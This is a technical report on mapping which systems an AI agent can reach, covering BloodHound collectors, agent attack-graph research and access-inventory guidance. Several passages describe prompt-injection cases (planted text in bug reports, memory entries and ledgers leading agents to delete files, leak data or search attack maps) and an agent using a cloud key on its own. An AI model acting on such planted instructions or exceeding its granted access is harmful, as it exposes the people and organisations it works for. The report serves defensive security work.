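| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |

Removing administrator rights from nine large groups, some with thousands of accounts, caused the sharp drop in the first round. Later rounds mostly stopped powerful accounts from signing in to machines they did not need to use. The simpler rules did worse because they ranked each group or account by its size and ignored its place in the network.

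The figure of 41 comes from a map with the accepted links deleted, so it doesn't measure what happened after people changed the settings. It also describes one organisation almost twenty years ago, before Windows had protections such as Credential Guard. Heat-ray is now mainly of historical interest, although its method of learning which changes an administrator will accept would also suit a modern network.

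### How BloodHound turns a directory into a graph

Active Directory is Microsoft's directory of a company's users, groups and computers. Pen Test Partners' *Bloodhound walkthrough. A Tool for Many Tradecrafts* explains that BloodHound uses separate programs, called collectors, to gather data from it, including access lists and the trust relationships between directories. BloodHound stores the data as a graph and searches it for attack paths.

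Suppose the developer belongs to a helpdesk group whose members can reset the finance manager's password. The directory records her membership and the group's right separately, but the map links her account to the group and the group to the manager's account. A search from her account, which her agent also uses, finds the manager's account two links away.

The security company SpecterOps makes BloodHound, which comes in a free Community Edition and a paid Enterprise version. BloodHound first covered Active Directory and later added Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory. In July 2025, the company introduced OpenGraph, a format for adding data from other platforms (SpecterOps, 2025). People who write data collectors can define new kinds of points and links, which BloodHound can search along with its own. One path can therefore start in a directory and end in a cloud account.

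OpenGraph sets the format of a link, but each collector's author decides how much evidence is enough to draw one. SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Library* lists more than 20 collectors, many by outside contributors, and warns that SpecterOps has not reviewed any of the linked code. A deployer has to find out what a link means in each collector before relying on a path that combines links from several collectors.

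A path search also follows one link at a time, so it can't by itself handle an item with two conditions, like the database in the earlier example that required both a network position and a password. The collector has to compute such combinations beforehand and add a single link for each result. This is harder if the two conditions belong to different platforms, because neither platform's collector gathers data on both.

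### A route from Okta through GitHub to AWS

SpecterOps' *Protecting GitHub Environments with BloodHound Enterprise* describes a client where any employee with an account set up through Okta, a sign-in service, could take over critical GitHub repositories. From there, they could use highly privileged AWS roles meant for CI jobs.

SpecterOps says that no review of a single platform would have found this route. Okta's settings could show that an employee may sign in to GitHub, but not what the repositories there can do. GitHub's settings could show who may change a workflow, but not the rights of the AWS role it uses. The role's policy in AWS would list a GitHub repository as trusted, but not the employees who could change it. An agent working under any of those employees' accounts would have had the same access.

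The account is a few sentences in a sales brochure and omits the client's name, the date and the settings responsible, so outsiders can't check it. The mechanism is credible, though, because a CI job runs whatever code is in the repository with the rights of its cloud role. Security Boulevard (2025), summarising another SpecterOps report, describes a similar case in which a signed-in Okta session on a MacBook led to privileged roles in both GitHub and AWS. The cause was overly broad OpenID Connect settings, the same weakness as letting any of a company's repositories take on a role.

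The route can also begin before Okta, in Active Directory. SpecterOps' *Attack Paths Don’t Stop at Identity Providers* (2026) gives the example of Cynthia, an engineer with broad access to her company's GitHub repositories. She signs in to GitHub through Okta, which takes her identity from Active Directory. There, the group containing all ordinary users has an attack path to her account. Her GitHub access is normal for her job, so a review of GitHub would show nothing unusual.

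### The GitHub, Tailscale and Ansible collectors

SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) announced the GitHub extension in March 2026, in early access. It collects:

- users, teams and roles
- repositories, branches and the rules protecting them
- workflows and deployment environments
- secrets and access tokens
- links to outside sign-in services and cloud accounts

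The extension is meant to show who can control a resource once GitHub has combined all the settings. For example, a rule may require approval for changes to the main branch, but a particular role may be able to bypass it. A list of settings would show the rule as active, but the map should still link people with that role to the branch. The announcement doesn't describe what the extension leaves out, so customers would have to test it against attack paths they already know about.

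SpecterOps' *Introducing TailscaleHound* (2026) describes a collector for the mesh VPN Tailscale. It maps users, groups, tags, devices, access rules, enrolment keys and the routes that subnet routers provide, using 39 kinds of point and 64 kinds of link. A path from a user to a device means only that the policy allows the connection. Tailscale SSH rules have their own links, which also record which account the user may sign in as on the other machine.

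The collector can read the tailnet's settings through Tailscale's API or work from the information available on one enrolled machine. The second method produces a narrower map and includes the access rules only if the user supplies a copy of the policy. The API method still misses some details, such as which devices come from outside the company, unless the user also has access to the admin console.

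TailscaleHound can also link Tailscale users to accounts in Microsoft's cloud directory by matching their sign-in names. This lets a path continue from one platform into the other, but the tool would not link the accounts of someone whose sign-in names differ.

The library lists a collector for Ansible called AnsibleHound, which covers Ansible Tower, an older name for the central controller, and AWX, the open-source project behind it. According to the entry, AnsibleHound maps an organisation's structure and permissions, but the entry doesn't define the links in the map or list what AnsibleHound omits. A deployer should check whether the links distinguish narrow job templates from ones that can run any script on any server.

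### The AWS collectors

SpecterOps announced an AWS extension for Enterprise customers in July 2026, initially as a beta. In August, it announced a free collector called AWSHound. According to SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026), the paid extension covers ten services, including storage, encryption keys, virtual machines and access management.

AWSHound works out effective permissions before it draws a link. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) gives the example of a deployment role whose own policy lets it assign other roles to cloud services. The role's permissions boundary doesn't include that right, so AWS would deny the request and AWSHound draws no link. A tool that read only the role's own policy would report a nonexistent route to a more powerful role.

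AWSHound has 156 kinds of link, but BloodHound's path search follows only 36 of them. The others record facts that don't give an account new access by themselves. For example, even if a role's policy lists an account as trusted, the account still needs its own permission to use the role. AWSHound records the trust as one link. It adds a second link, which the search can follow, only if the account also has that permission.

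AWSHound also combines some permissions in advance. The rights to create a role, give it a policy and use it each give limited access alone, but together they can give full control of the AWS account. AWSHound draws one link for the combination and records the policies behind it.

The path search stops when an account reads a secret, because AWSHound collects the secret's name but not its value, and the name alone doesn't establish what the secret opens. In the earlier worked example, the map could show that the agent can read the database password, but not that the password gives access to the database. SecretHound, another collector in the library, partly fills this gap by linking secrets that scanners have found to the platforms they belong to.

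AWSHound leaves out network rules, the code of cloud functions and everything inside Kubernetes clusters, which many companies use to run their applications. It also omits assignments in IAM Identity Center, AWS's service for giving staff access to several accounts, and it skips file storage by default. Unless the user collects the organisation's policies, AWSHound can't apply their limits and may draw links for access that AWS would deny.

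When released, neither AWS collector covered Amazon Bedrock, though SpecterOps plans to add support for it. AWSHound collects every role in an account, so it would include the overly broad AgentCore role that Unit 42 found. But it wouldn't show the agents running under that role or the other agents they could start.

### The Microsoft agent extension

Entra Agent ID gives AI agents their own identities in Microsoft's cloud directory. According to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), it builds on Entra's existing accounts for software and adds new objects such as blueprints, from which a company can create many agent identities. Datadog Security Labs notes that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, already uses agent identities. A company that builds agents there may therefore have agent identities it did not plan for.

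*Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes an extension that collects blueprints, agent identities and their owners, along with Copilot Studio agents and Power Automate workflows. The extension links each blueprint to every identity under it, because someone who controls the blueprint may gain the access of all those identities. It then traces their access into the rest of Microsoft's cloud.

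Another link, "acts as", joins a Copilot Studio agent to the person who built it if the agent uses that person's credentials. Anyone allowed to use the agent may then be able to use its maker's access through it, as with the invoice workflow that ran under the finance manager's account. Some agents accept requests from anyone who has their URL, without sign-in, so a route on the map can begin with a stranger and end at a system that only the maker can open.

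The extension draws an "acts as" link only after confirming that the agent doesn't use the caller's own rights. It leaves out several relationships it can't yet collect reliably, including who shares a connection, which identity a connection gives access to, and who has permission only to run a workflow. If the finance manager had built his workflow in Power Automate and let the developer run but not edit it, the map could miss her route to the invoices. The extension also covers Microsoft's Foundry platform only partly and doesn't yet include Foundry agents. It was in preview in July 2026, and SpecterOps' *BloodHound Enterprise Beta Access* still lists it among the features customers can apply to test.

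### Conditions, missing platforms and old data

Some AWS permissions apply only under conditions, such as a request from a certain network address or a sign-in with a second factor. AWSHound can't determine these details in advance, so it keeps any link that a grant might allow, records the condition on it, and ignores any denial it can't confirm would apply. Many of its paths are therefore only possible, and a reviewer has to check whether an agent could meet the conditions. For example, an agent on the company's network would satisfy a rule that only checks the network address.

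The Entra extension takes the opposite approach to uncertainty and leaves out links it can't confirm. Shamir argues that a graph is useful only if its links have meanings the company can defend. A map that combines data from both collectors may therefore include false routes in AWS and omit real ones in Microsoft's services.

Platforms without a collector leave larger gaps. The library has no entry for n8n, so the developer's access to the accounting system through the manager's n8n workflow might not appear anywhere. An n8n collector may still exist, because the library is incomplete and doesn't list TailscaleHound either. A company's own procedures can also create access that standard collectors don't record. One example in the library is self-service websites where managers can reset their staff's passwords. BloodHound's default links don't capture this access, but a collector called ManagerOfHound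 adds it.

If AWSHound can't access one of an organisation's accounts while collecting data, it logs the failure and continues with the rest. The finished map is then incomplete, and it makes the organisation look safer than it is to anyone who hasn't read the log.

A complete map soon goes out of date. SpecterOps says access in a large AWS environment can change thousands of times a day. Heat-ray's data had the same problem on a smaller scale, because the organisation checked each machine's list of administrators only periodically. Dunagan and colleagues also warned that a compromised machine could report false settings. They took the sign-in records from a central server, where a single machine couldn't alter them. A company that gives an agent administrator rights on a machine has a similar reason not to rely on that machine's own report.

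### Choosing which links to remove

SpecterOps advises customers to look for choke points, links that many routes share. *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (Kohler, 2026) describes a CI account for development that can reach production through a series of more powerful roles. No single policy grants development access to production, and removing any one link would close that route.

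The best link to remove depends on who still needs it, which a count of attack routes can't show. Heat-ray presented its suggested removals to an administrator for review. The researchers accepted fewer than one in five because the rest were unsuitable.

Heat-ray aimed to reduce how far any ordinary machine could reach, because losing thousands of desktops would be serious even if the most important servers were safe. BloodHound at first concentrated on the accounts that control the whole directory, but its enterprise customers can now define "privilege zones" around other things they want to protect, such as a repository or a customer database. A deployer could take the agent's account as the starting point and check whether any route leads from it into a protected zone.

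According to Techzine's *BloodHound sniffs out attack paths in Okta, GitHub, and Mac environments*, SpecterOps says that its customers reduce their risk by an average of 35% in the first month, and that fixing one critical problem blocks more than 17,000 attack paths on average. These are a seller's claims. "Risk" could mean many things, and the number of blocked paths is easy to inflate. If 100 accounts share one link that leads to 170 systems, removing that link closes 17,000 paths, even if nobody would have used most of them.

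SpecterOps' figures for how often breaches involve such paths also vary. Its estimate was about 80% when it launched the GitHub and Okta extensions, according to SecurityBrief UK, but its beta page gives 97%. SpecterOps cites no independent evaluation in its announcements of the GitHub, Okta, AWS and Entra extensions. In the AWS announcement, it says false positives are "near zero" but gives no test results. A useful evaluation would compare the mapped routes with requests the platforms actually accept or refuse, as Barnett and colleagues did for AWS's own policy model. It would also have to look for real routes the map missed.

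### Protecting the map itself

A map of every route to a company's most important systems would be valuable to an intruder. Dunagan and colleagues studied only one organisation in detail because the data was sensitive, and they withheld exact counts above 1,000 machines. They recommended protecting the map's database as carefully as the systems that supplied the data.

*The FBI ARTEX Advisory and the Paths to Your Critical Systems* (Kohler, 2026) describes an FBI warning about AI agents that map identity attack paths in hours. Keeping a map of these paths secret doesn't close them, so a company has to remove dangerous links as well as restrict who can see them.

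The free edition of BloodHound runs on a company's own machines, and AWSHound's output can stay there too. For BloodHound Enterprise, SpecterOps (2026) added controls in March that limit each user to particular domains, accounts or organisations. Customers can also now manage their own encryption keys, so they don't have to rely on SpecterOps to protect the keys that encrypt their attack-path maps.

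The collectors need protection as well. They only read settings, but a standing credential that can read every account's settings is powerful. AWSHound can scan a whole organisation through a role that AWS normally creates with full administrator rights in each member account. SpecterOps publishes the narrower set of permissions that collection requires, so a company can create a separate role with only those permissions.

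In July 2026, SpecterOps also introduced BloodHound Hunter, an MCP server that lets approved AI agents use the map to investigate problems and suggest fixes. An agent with this access could look up the routes leading from its own account. If the developer's coding agent had it, an attacker could plant text in a bug report telling the agent to look up those routes. A company can reduce this risk by giving the map to a separate agent that doesn't read text from strangers and has no permission to change the systems shown on the map.

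## Graphs of agents and their declared tools

BloodHound's maps show which accounts and systems an agent could reach, but not how a stranger's text could get the agent to use that access. For example, the developer's coding agent might save a note while reading a bug report, then follow the note a week later in another project, but an ordinary attack graph has no node for the note.

Graphs designed for agents add nodes or links for:

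- prompts, which set the agent's role and task
- the model, because some models follow planted instructions more readily than others
- memory, which can carry text from one task to another
- tools and their descriptions, which the agent reads when it chooses an action
- messages, through which one agent can influence another

A deployer also needs to know whether such a graph covers the agent's surroundings. For an agent with a general command line, these include the other programs, stored credentials and network connections on the machine.

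### ATAG and teams of agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, June 2025) extends the attack-graph program MulVAL to applications in which several agents work together. It converts a description of the application into logical facts. These record which agent receives the user's request, which one produces the final output, which agents exchange messages or data, and which ones contact the internet or a mail server. They also record each agent's model, that model's known weaknesses and any missing safeguards.

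The weaknesses come from a database that the researchers started because they found no standard catalogue of attacks on language models. The database had 44 records covering 37 model versions, based on three papers and the researchers' own tests.

ATAG then applies rules to these facts. Under one rule, an agent is open to prompt injection if it receives the user's input, its model has a matching weakness and nothing checks the input. ATAG uses other rules to infer what this makes possible for the next agent.

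The researchers tested ATAG on a trip planner with three agents and an email responder with five, all using GPT-4o-mini. The trip planner's graph has 18 nodes (12 facts, three rules and three results). It shows how planted text accepted by the first agent could influence the second agent's web research and put false information in the third agent's itinerary. The email responder's graph ends with a leak of private email.

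Gandhi and colleagues report that ATAG captured every attack they demonstrated. However, they wrote the rules for these two scenarios, so the tests show that ATAG can represent known attacks but not that it can find new ones. They leave larger applications to future work.

ATAG represents a command line as a fact containing only the agent's name and the tool's name. It has no fact for the machine an agent runs on or the account it runs under, and the paper doesn't discuss the machine's other programs or credentials. ATAG includes network connections only if they appear in the description of the application. None of the rules for the two scenarios uses the tool fact, so giving the trip planner a command line would not change its graph.

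ATAG's risk score has the same gap. It estimates the impact of compromising an agent by counting the agent's interactions with other agents, then multiplies this by the attack's success rate. An agent with a command line and one neighbour could therefore score lower than an agent with five neighbours and no tools. MulVAL already has rules for machines, so someone could probably connect graphs of agents to graphs of machines, but ATAG doesn't.

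### Agent-BOM and the record of a run

A software bill of materials lists a program's components. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) presents Agent-BOM, which combines a similar list for agents with a record of what the agents did.

The graph has two layers. The static layer contains the agent, its code, model, prompts, tools, skills and long-term memory. The runtime layer contains incoming text, the agent's goal, context, reasoning, decisions and actions, and the results of those actions. Links show, for example, that the agent read a memory entry before choosing a tool, or that it sent a message to another agent. Labels record details such as whether a source was trustworthy and whether the user confirmed an action.

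This helps an investigator distinguish actions that look identical in an ordinary log, such as an agent deleting a file because the user asked it to and an agent deleting a file because of an instruction planted in its memory. Each audit rule in Agent-BOM has four parts: where to start, how to trace back to the cause, how to trace forward to the effect, and what conditions make the path a violation.

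Li and colleagues tested Agent-BOM on OpenClaw, running GPT-5. They built the graph from configuration files and logs, and added code to OpenClaw to record steps that its logs missed. They staged four cases covering the ten risks on a list from OWASP, a software security foundation:

- a planted memory that led to the deletion of the agent's workspace
- a weather add-on that also copied private data
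- an altered message that spread the wrong task through a team of three agents
- a malicious agent that caused another agent to send email without the user's confirmation

Agent-BOM reconstructed the path in all four. The paper reports no tests on ordinary runs, no false alarm rate and no measure of how much the recording slowed OpenClaw.

In the first case, the agent used a tool that executes commands. The graph includes the command and the deletion, but not what else the tool could have reached. Agent-BOM treats such a tool as a single node and deliberately omits low-level events. It can record a credential or network connection if the agent's use of it appears in the logs, but this record helps an investigator more than someone deciding whether to grant access.

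The researchers also assume that the operating system and any sandbox are secure. That is reasonable for studying the agent's behaviour, but a command line on a perfectly secure operating system can still use every credential its account can read.

### AgentSecGraph and the agent's source code

AgentSecGraph, from October 2026, examines an agent's source code without running it. It finds each sensitive operation, such as running a command or writing a file, and draws a small graph around it (Cui, 2026, *Beyond Predefined Sinks*). Its nodes represent the surrounding code, the source of the input, any crossing from untrusted to trusted material, possible safeguards and the operation's general effect.

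Cui gives three versions of a tool that runs a command. In one, the agent's input goes straight into the command. In another, the code replaces that input with fixed text, so the agent can't influence the command. In the last, the code first checks the input against a list of permitted values. A plain list of operations would show all three as identical, but AgentSecGraph distinguishes them. Its links have names such as "may guard" because reading the code can't prove that a safeguard works.

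Cui ran it on 67 public code repositories with 37,542 source files. It found 23,866 sensitive operations in 51 minutes on a laptop. The main categories for judging an agent's reach were:

| Operation | Number found | Input may influence it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands | 2,722 | 34.3% | 11.6% |
| Calling external tools | 5,344 | 11.3% | 1.4% |
| Writing files | 5,013 | 84.1% | 12.6% |
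| Accessing credentials | 2,548 | 9.9% | 17.8% |
| All categories | 23,866 | 41.2% | 12.9% |

Most of these operations are probably legitimate. Cui reproduced 22 behaviours in controlled tests and confirmed one vulnerability. Another case was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had enough protection under the conditions tested. The 22 were not a random sample, so they don't show how common vulnerabilities are.

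The paper also reports that the graphs preserve 91.1% of the relevant security context, compared with 20% for a plain list of operations. This comparison covers only nine cases from two repositories. It also counts five kinds of information, and a plain list contains only one of them by design, so the list could not score above 20%.

Cui states explicitly that AgentSecGraph doesn't infer a deployed agent's identity, its ambient permissions or what it is authorized to do while running. It can record privileges that the source code states, but it found none for any of the 23,866 operations. The same code therefore produces the same graph whether it runs in an empty container or on the developer's laptop. A graph may show that the agent's code reads a credential, but not which systems that credential gives access to.

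### AgentLens and routes confirmed by testing

AgentLens (Lv, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) goes further by running the agent to check whether a suspected route works.

AgentLens first builds a graph from the agent's code and configuration. The nodes are components such as tools, memory and the interface to the model, and the links show how they call one another and pass data. AgentLens then adds weaknesses known from public reports or found by an AI scan of the code, along with the agent's safeguards. It searches for routes from outside input, such as a prompt or an uploaded file, to a sensitive operation. For each route, a language model writes a test conversation. AgentLens runs it in a test environment with the agent's normal safeguards on and checks for a security violation.

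The researchers tested five open-source coding agents:

| Agent | Nodes with possible weaknesses | Routes tested | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

Auditing an agent took about 40 minutes on average. The number of possible weaknesses poorly predicted the number of confirmed vulnerabilities. Goose had nearly ten times as many possible weaknesses as Roo-Code but only two more confirmed vulnerabilities.

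Twelve of the 44 vulnerabilities have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Six of these involve code injection, and two let an agent read or change files outside its workspace. Some depend on the user's cooperation. Aider, for example, asks before it fetches a web address but doesn't check whether the address belongs to an internal system.

The 44 vulnerabilities don't give a detection rate because nobody knows how many the five agents contain. To measure one, Lv and colleagues tested AgentLens on 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, and it found 15 with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens used, found at most two on its own, which suggests that AgentLens didn't succeed just because the model had memorized public reports. In Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, AgentLens found 11 vulnerabilities, while an earlier testing program called AgentFuzz found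 three and a code scanner called Agent Audit found none.

AgentLens treats a system-command tool as a sensitive operation, so its routes end there. The paper describes no nodes for the machine's other programs, credentials or connections. A test could still reveal some of them, because it runs the agent and observes the effects. The researchers list access to credentials among the consequences they found. But such a test shows only what one command did on a test machine, which may hold different credentials from the machine where a company installs the agent.

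### SEAgent and decisions during a run

A graph can also help block an action before it happens. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) introduced SEAgent. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy overrides the choices of individual programs. In the paper, "privilege escalation" means any action beyond what the user's request requires, even if the account is allowed to take it.

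While an agent works on a request, SEAgent builds a graph of the users, agents, tools and document databases involved, with links showing how information passes between them. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against its policies and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. It allows the call if no policy matches.

The policies mainly use fixed labels. Each tool has five:

| What the label describes | Possible values |
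|---|---|
| What the tool acts on | Local, external or physical |
| Type of action | Read, write or execute |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate or high |
| Reliability of its output | Trusted or unfiltered |
| Privacy of its output | General or personal |

One SEAgent policy blocks a tool of moderate or high sensitivity from writing or executing if unfiltered information from an external tool came earlier on the path. For example, if an agent read a web page and then tried to unlock the front door, SEAgent would block the attempt.

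SEAgent clears the graph and the agent's context after each request, because an old web search could otherwise block an unrelated task. When a new request needs earlier information, a separate memory component restores it along with the links showing where it came from.

SEAgent stopped every attack in two sets of tests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Against an undefended agent, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time in AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, chat and travel tasks, and between 7% and 80% of the time in InjecAgent, depending on the type of attack.

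Ji and colleagues measured the costs on different tasks:

- **False alarms:** without the memory component, SEAgent wrongly blocked two of 214 ordinary tasks, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia.
- **Accuracy:** with the memory component, the average share of correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3%.
- **Running costs:** the memory component also increased the amount of text the model processed by about a third. Average task time rose from under two seconds to between three and six.
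- **Longer conversations:** in two scenarios with several agents, the model processed about 32% and 39% less text than without SEAgent. Policy checks took six milliseconds or less.

The researchers turned off labelling and enforcement in the scenarios with several agents, so those savings come from the memory component and don't reflect the effects of blocking. They also didn't measure false alarms on the two sets of tests used for the attacks. An agent in those tests might have to read outside material before making a change, and SEAgent could block the change.

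The perfect defence also depends on correct labels. A language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. Their labels differed most often on sensitivity. For example, the model rated a web-browsing tool as low, and people rated it as moderate.

SEAgent also assumes that agents exceed their task only when hostile outside input prompts them to. If the developer's agent decided by itself to use a cloud key, there might be no untrusted source on the path for a policy to match.

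These labels don't suit a general command line, which can read a local file or contact an outside service but gets only one value for what it acts on. If the company labels it highly sensitive, the policy above could stop the developer's agent from running a test after reading a library's documentation online, but if the company labels it low, the policy will never block any command. A policy can also check a command's text, but that may not show which credentials the program it starts will use. SEAgent's graph has no nodes for the machine's other programs, stored credentials or network connections.

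### What a "shell" node leaves out

Suppose the developer's agent has three declared tools: a file reader, a file editor and a shell, which is a program that provides a command line. A graph of its tools might contain only those three nodes, but the shell also lets the agent use her repository token, saved connections, cloud keys and access to the mesh VPN.

In the earlier worked example, an account with a workflow tool and a CI runner could reach eight items. If the agent reaches those two tools through its shell, a complete calculation gives nine, because it also counts the shell. If the list has no links from the shell to anything else, the same calculation counts only the shell.

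The missing links can also make a restriction look more effective than it is. If the company removes the tool that reads files, the graph will show the agent as unable to read them, although it still can through the shell. Counting tools is also misleading, because an agent with only a shell could reach more than an agent with dozens of narrow tools.

Renaming a tool or narrowing its description may not limit what an agent can do with it. A tool called "run tests" may be almost as powerful as a shell under the same account if the agent can edit the tests.

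An agent's developers can sensibly leave the host machine out of the graph. Aider's developers can examine its code, but they can't know which keys each user keeps on a laptop. A company deploying Aider can find out, and it needs to add links from the shell to the account the shell runs under, and from that account to its files, credentials, programs and network connections. In an empty container with no credentials or network access, the shell may lead to almost nothing else.

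## Taking an inventory before access is granted

Before a company gives an agent access to a machine, it can list what the agent would be able to reach and remove what the task doesn't need. Official guidance covers several parts of such a list but offers little help with tracing what each tool gives the agent access to, so that part of the procedure has to come from the research on calculating reach.

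### What published guidance asks companies to record

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agents from six government agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The document, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommends keeping:

- a registry that links each agent's identity to the roles it may use, which the company regularly compares with the agents actually running
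- a registry of components from outside suppliers
- a list of approved tools and versions
- a log of changes to agents' identities and privileges

The agencies also recommend refusing access to any agent missing from the first registry. They call all of this "recommended best practices", so it isn't legally required. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to exclude an agent whose changes go straight to production.

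A list of approved tools doesn't show what an agent can reach through them. The guidance comes closest to addressing this in an appendix, which advises companies to include a component only if its owner fully understands it, "including possible external effects and processes that it may trigger". It also recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in how a system's parts interact, but doesn't show how to apply it to an agent's access.

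The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper made up mostly of questions. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask which details an agent's identity must include, whether those details should change with each task, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Their proposed project would link agents' actions to the people they work for and track where the agents' data comes from, but they don't yet ask companies to record anything.

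Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the paper received over 600 formal responses and describes the NCCoE project as still "planned". The project's page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites further comments with no closing date.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes ten risks, three of which bear most directly on an inventory: misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, and weaknesses in third-party components. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains the second as agents reusing, escalating or leaking access they have inherited. A deployer could therefore record each tool, each credential and who set it up, and the source of each component.

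OpenAI, which sells agents, describes a fuller inventory than any of these bodies. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) asks companies to record, for every agent in testing or production:

- the person accountable for it
- its business purpose
- the systems and data it can reach
- the actions it can take

A second inventory lists approved tools and connections, the agents that may use them, and the effect each should have. OpenAI doesn't explain how to find out what an agent can reach. A company that only copied the agent's configuration into the third field would miss most of what the agent can reach.

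### From the task to a decision on each item

Combining this guidance with the methods for calculating reach gives a procedure of six steps. For the developer's coding agent, they would be:

1. Write down the task, the agent's identity and the person responsible. The task here is to fix failing tests in one repository and propose the changes. The joint guidance recommends recording the identity and its roles, and OpenAI adds the owner and purpose.
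2. List the installed tools, usable credentials, jobs the agent could start, open sessions and network connections. The joint guidance recommends a list of approved tools. Adding jobs and sessions goes beyond it, but both can give an agent access without any key on the laptop.
3. Work out the account's effective privileges. The agencies recommend minimum privileges without explaining how to calculate existing ones, so the method comes from each platform's rules.
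4. Trace what each item leads to, then what those things lead to, until nothing new appears. This step comes entirely from the research on attack graphs.
5. Compare the result with the task. The agencies and NIST both recommend least privilege. Applying it to everything the agent can reach, and not just to its direct permissions, is an inference from Miller's distinction between permission and authority.
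6. Remove the excess, isolate the agent from it, or accept it knowingly. The joint guidance recommends minimum privileges and isolation, and its appendix expects owners to accept the risks of the components they use. Giving each acceptance a named person and an end date is a further addition.

On the laptop, the fourth step would reveal several routes. The repository token leads through a CI runner to production. The workflow platform leads to the finance manager's invoices, a saved connection leads to the office PC and its stock program, and the mesh VPN leads to internal services. The agent only has to change code and run tests, so it needs only the start of the first route.

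The company could therefore disconnect the agent from the workflow platform, move it into a container without the saved connections or the VPN, and require someone other than the developer to approve deployments. It would then repeat the trace, since there may be a second route to the same place. For example, a database password removed from the laptop's settings might also be in a file in the repository.

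Some excess access will remain, for example when the agent needs a runner that other teams share, and the company may decide to accept it. OpenAI suggests judging such cases by the most serious outcome an agent can bring about before another independent decision. The company may reasonably accept a test job that can at worst spoil a test database, but it probably shouldn't accept one that can also publish a release without approval.

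The comparison also has to cover combinations of abilities. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that can read sensitive data and send messages outside the company. Each ability may suit the task, but an agent with both could leak the data.

### Who can answer for each kind of tool

The developer can list the programs on her laptop, but other people know most of what those programs can reach. The questions below are based on the settings that control each kind of tool, not on official guidance.

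| Tool family | Record to consult | Question to answer | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CI runners | Workflow files, the repository's token settings and the conditions on cloud roles | What could a job do if the agent changed the code it runs? | The repository's administrator, with the cloud account's owner |
| Automation platforms | Stored connections and the lists of who can run or edit each workflow | Whose rights does each workflow use, and can the agent change its steps or input? | The owner of the workflow or connection |
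| Remote desktop and remote management | Saved connections, each target's list of permitted users, sharing settings and console roles | Which machines can the agent control, and who is signed in on them? | The administrator of the target machines |
| Mesh VPNs | The access policy, device tags, routes and enrolment keys | Which services accept connections from this device, and which need no further login? | The network administrator, with each service's owner |

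Someone then has to combine the answers, because separate reviews can miss a route that crosses two systems, as with the database in the earlier worked example. That person also needs a rule for missing answers. If nobody knows what a workflow's stored connection can do, it is safer to record it as "unknown" and treat the whole connected account as reachable than to leave the entry blank. Mapping tools such as BloodHound can fill in some answers automatically, but only for the platforms they cover.

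### Agents whose needs change with each task

Cloudflare, which sells network security services, published an access model in August 2026 that challenges the use of a list made in advance. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock points out that one agent service may carry out many tasks, each needing different systems for a few minutes. A list that covers every task gives each of them too much access, while one written for a single task won't suit the next. Companies often review employees' access every quarter, but Silverlock argues that agents need limits a system can apply in real time.

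In this model, a company writes a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, software calculates the most the agent may do:

C = T ∩ H ∩ S ∩ P,

where T is what the template allows, H is what the person or system requesting the task may do, S is what the agent service may do, and P is what the owners of the affected systems permit. The agent gets a credential that expires no later than the task ends, and software outside the model checks each action against C. Certain events, such as reading protected data, reduce C further. Nothing can enlarge it until somebody authorises a new task.

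Silverlock illustrates this with an agent that reconciles a company's accounts every night. The agent collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. It may also contact the processor's support service about certain problems. The report is protected, so the system removes the agent's access to the processor and its support service before the agent sees it. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do this, and the system blocks the attempt. The example is invented, and Silverlock reports no tests of the model.

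Templates suit work like this because every run needs the same few systems, so the company can reuse one template. They suit coding agents less well, because nobody knows in advance what access a fix will require. The company can write a generous template, which again gives the agent some access it doesn't need, or a strict one, which will block some legitimate work until somebody authorises a new task.

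### How a credential broker works

A credential broker issues short-lived credentials so that the agent doesn't have to hold permanent ones. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman describes a design with two separate parts, which he has submitted as an early draft to the IETF, the internet standards body. One part decides whether to approve a request but can't see any credentials. The other issues credentials but acts only on approvals signed by the first. An intruder who took over only one part could not both approve a request and issue a credential for it.

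In Hartman's example, an agent monitors cloud systems. It reads performance figures, queries a database, creates a ticket if something looks wrong and notifies the staff on call. Without a broker, it holds permanent credentials for all four services. With one, it proceeds as follows:

1. The agent proves its identity and states that it needs to read the performance figures.
2. The deciding part checks the agent's rights, its usual behaviour and whether the request suits the task.
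3. The issuing part creates a read-only credential that lasts 60 seconds.
4. The agent uses it, then makes a new request for the database.

The broker approves low-risk requests automatically. Moderate-risk requests need a person's approval, and the most serious requests need a person to approve them immediately and confirm their identity with a second factor.

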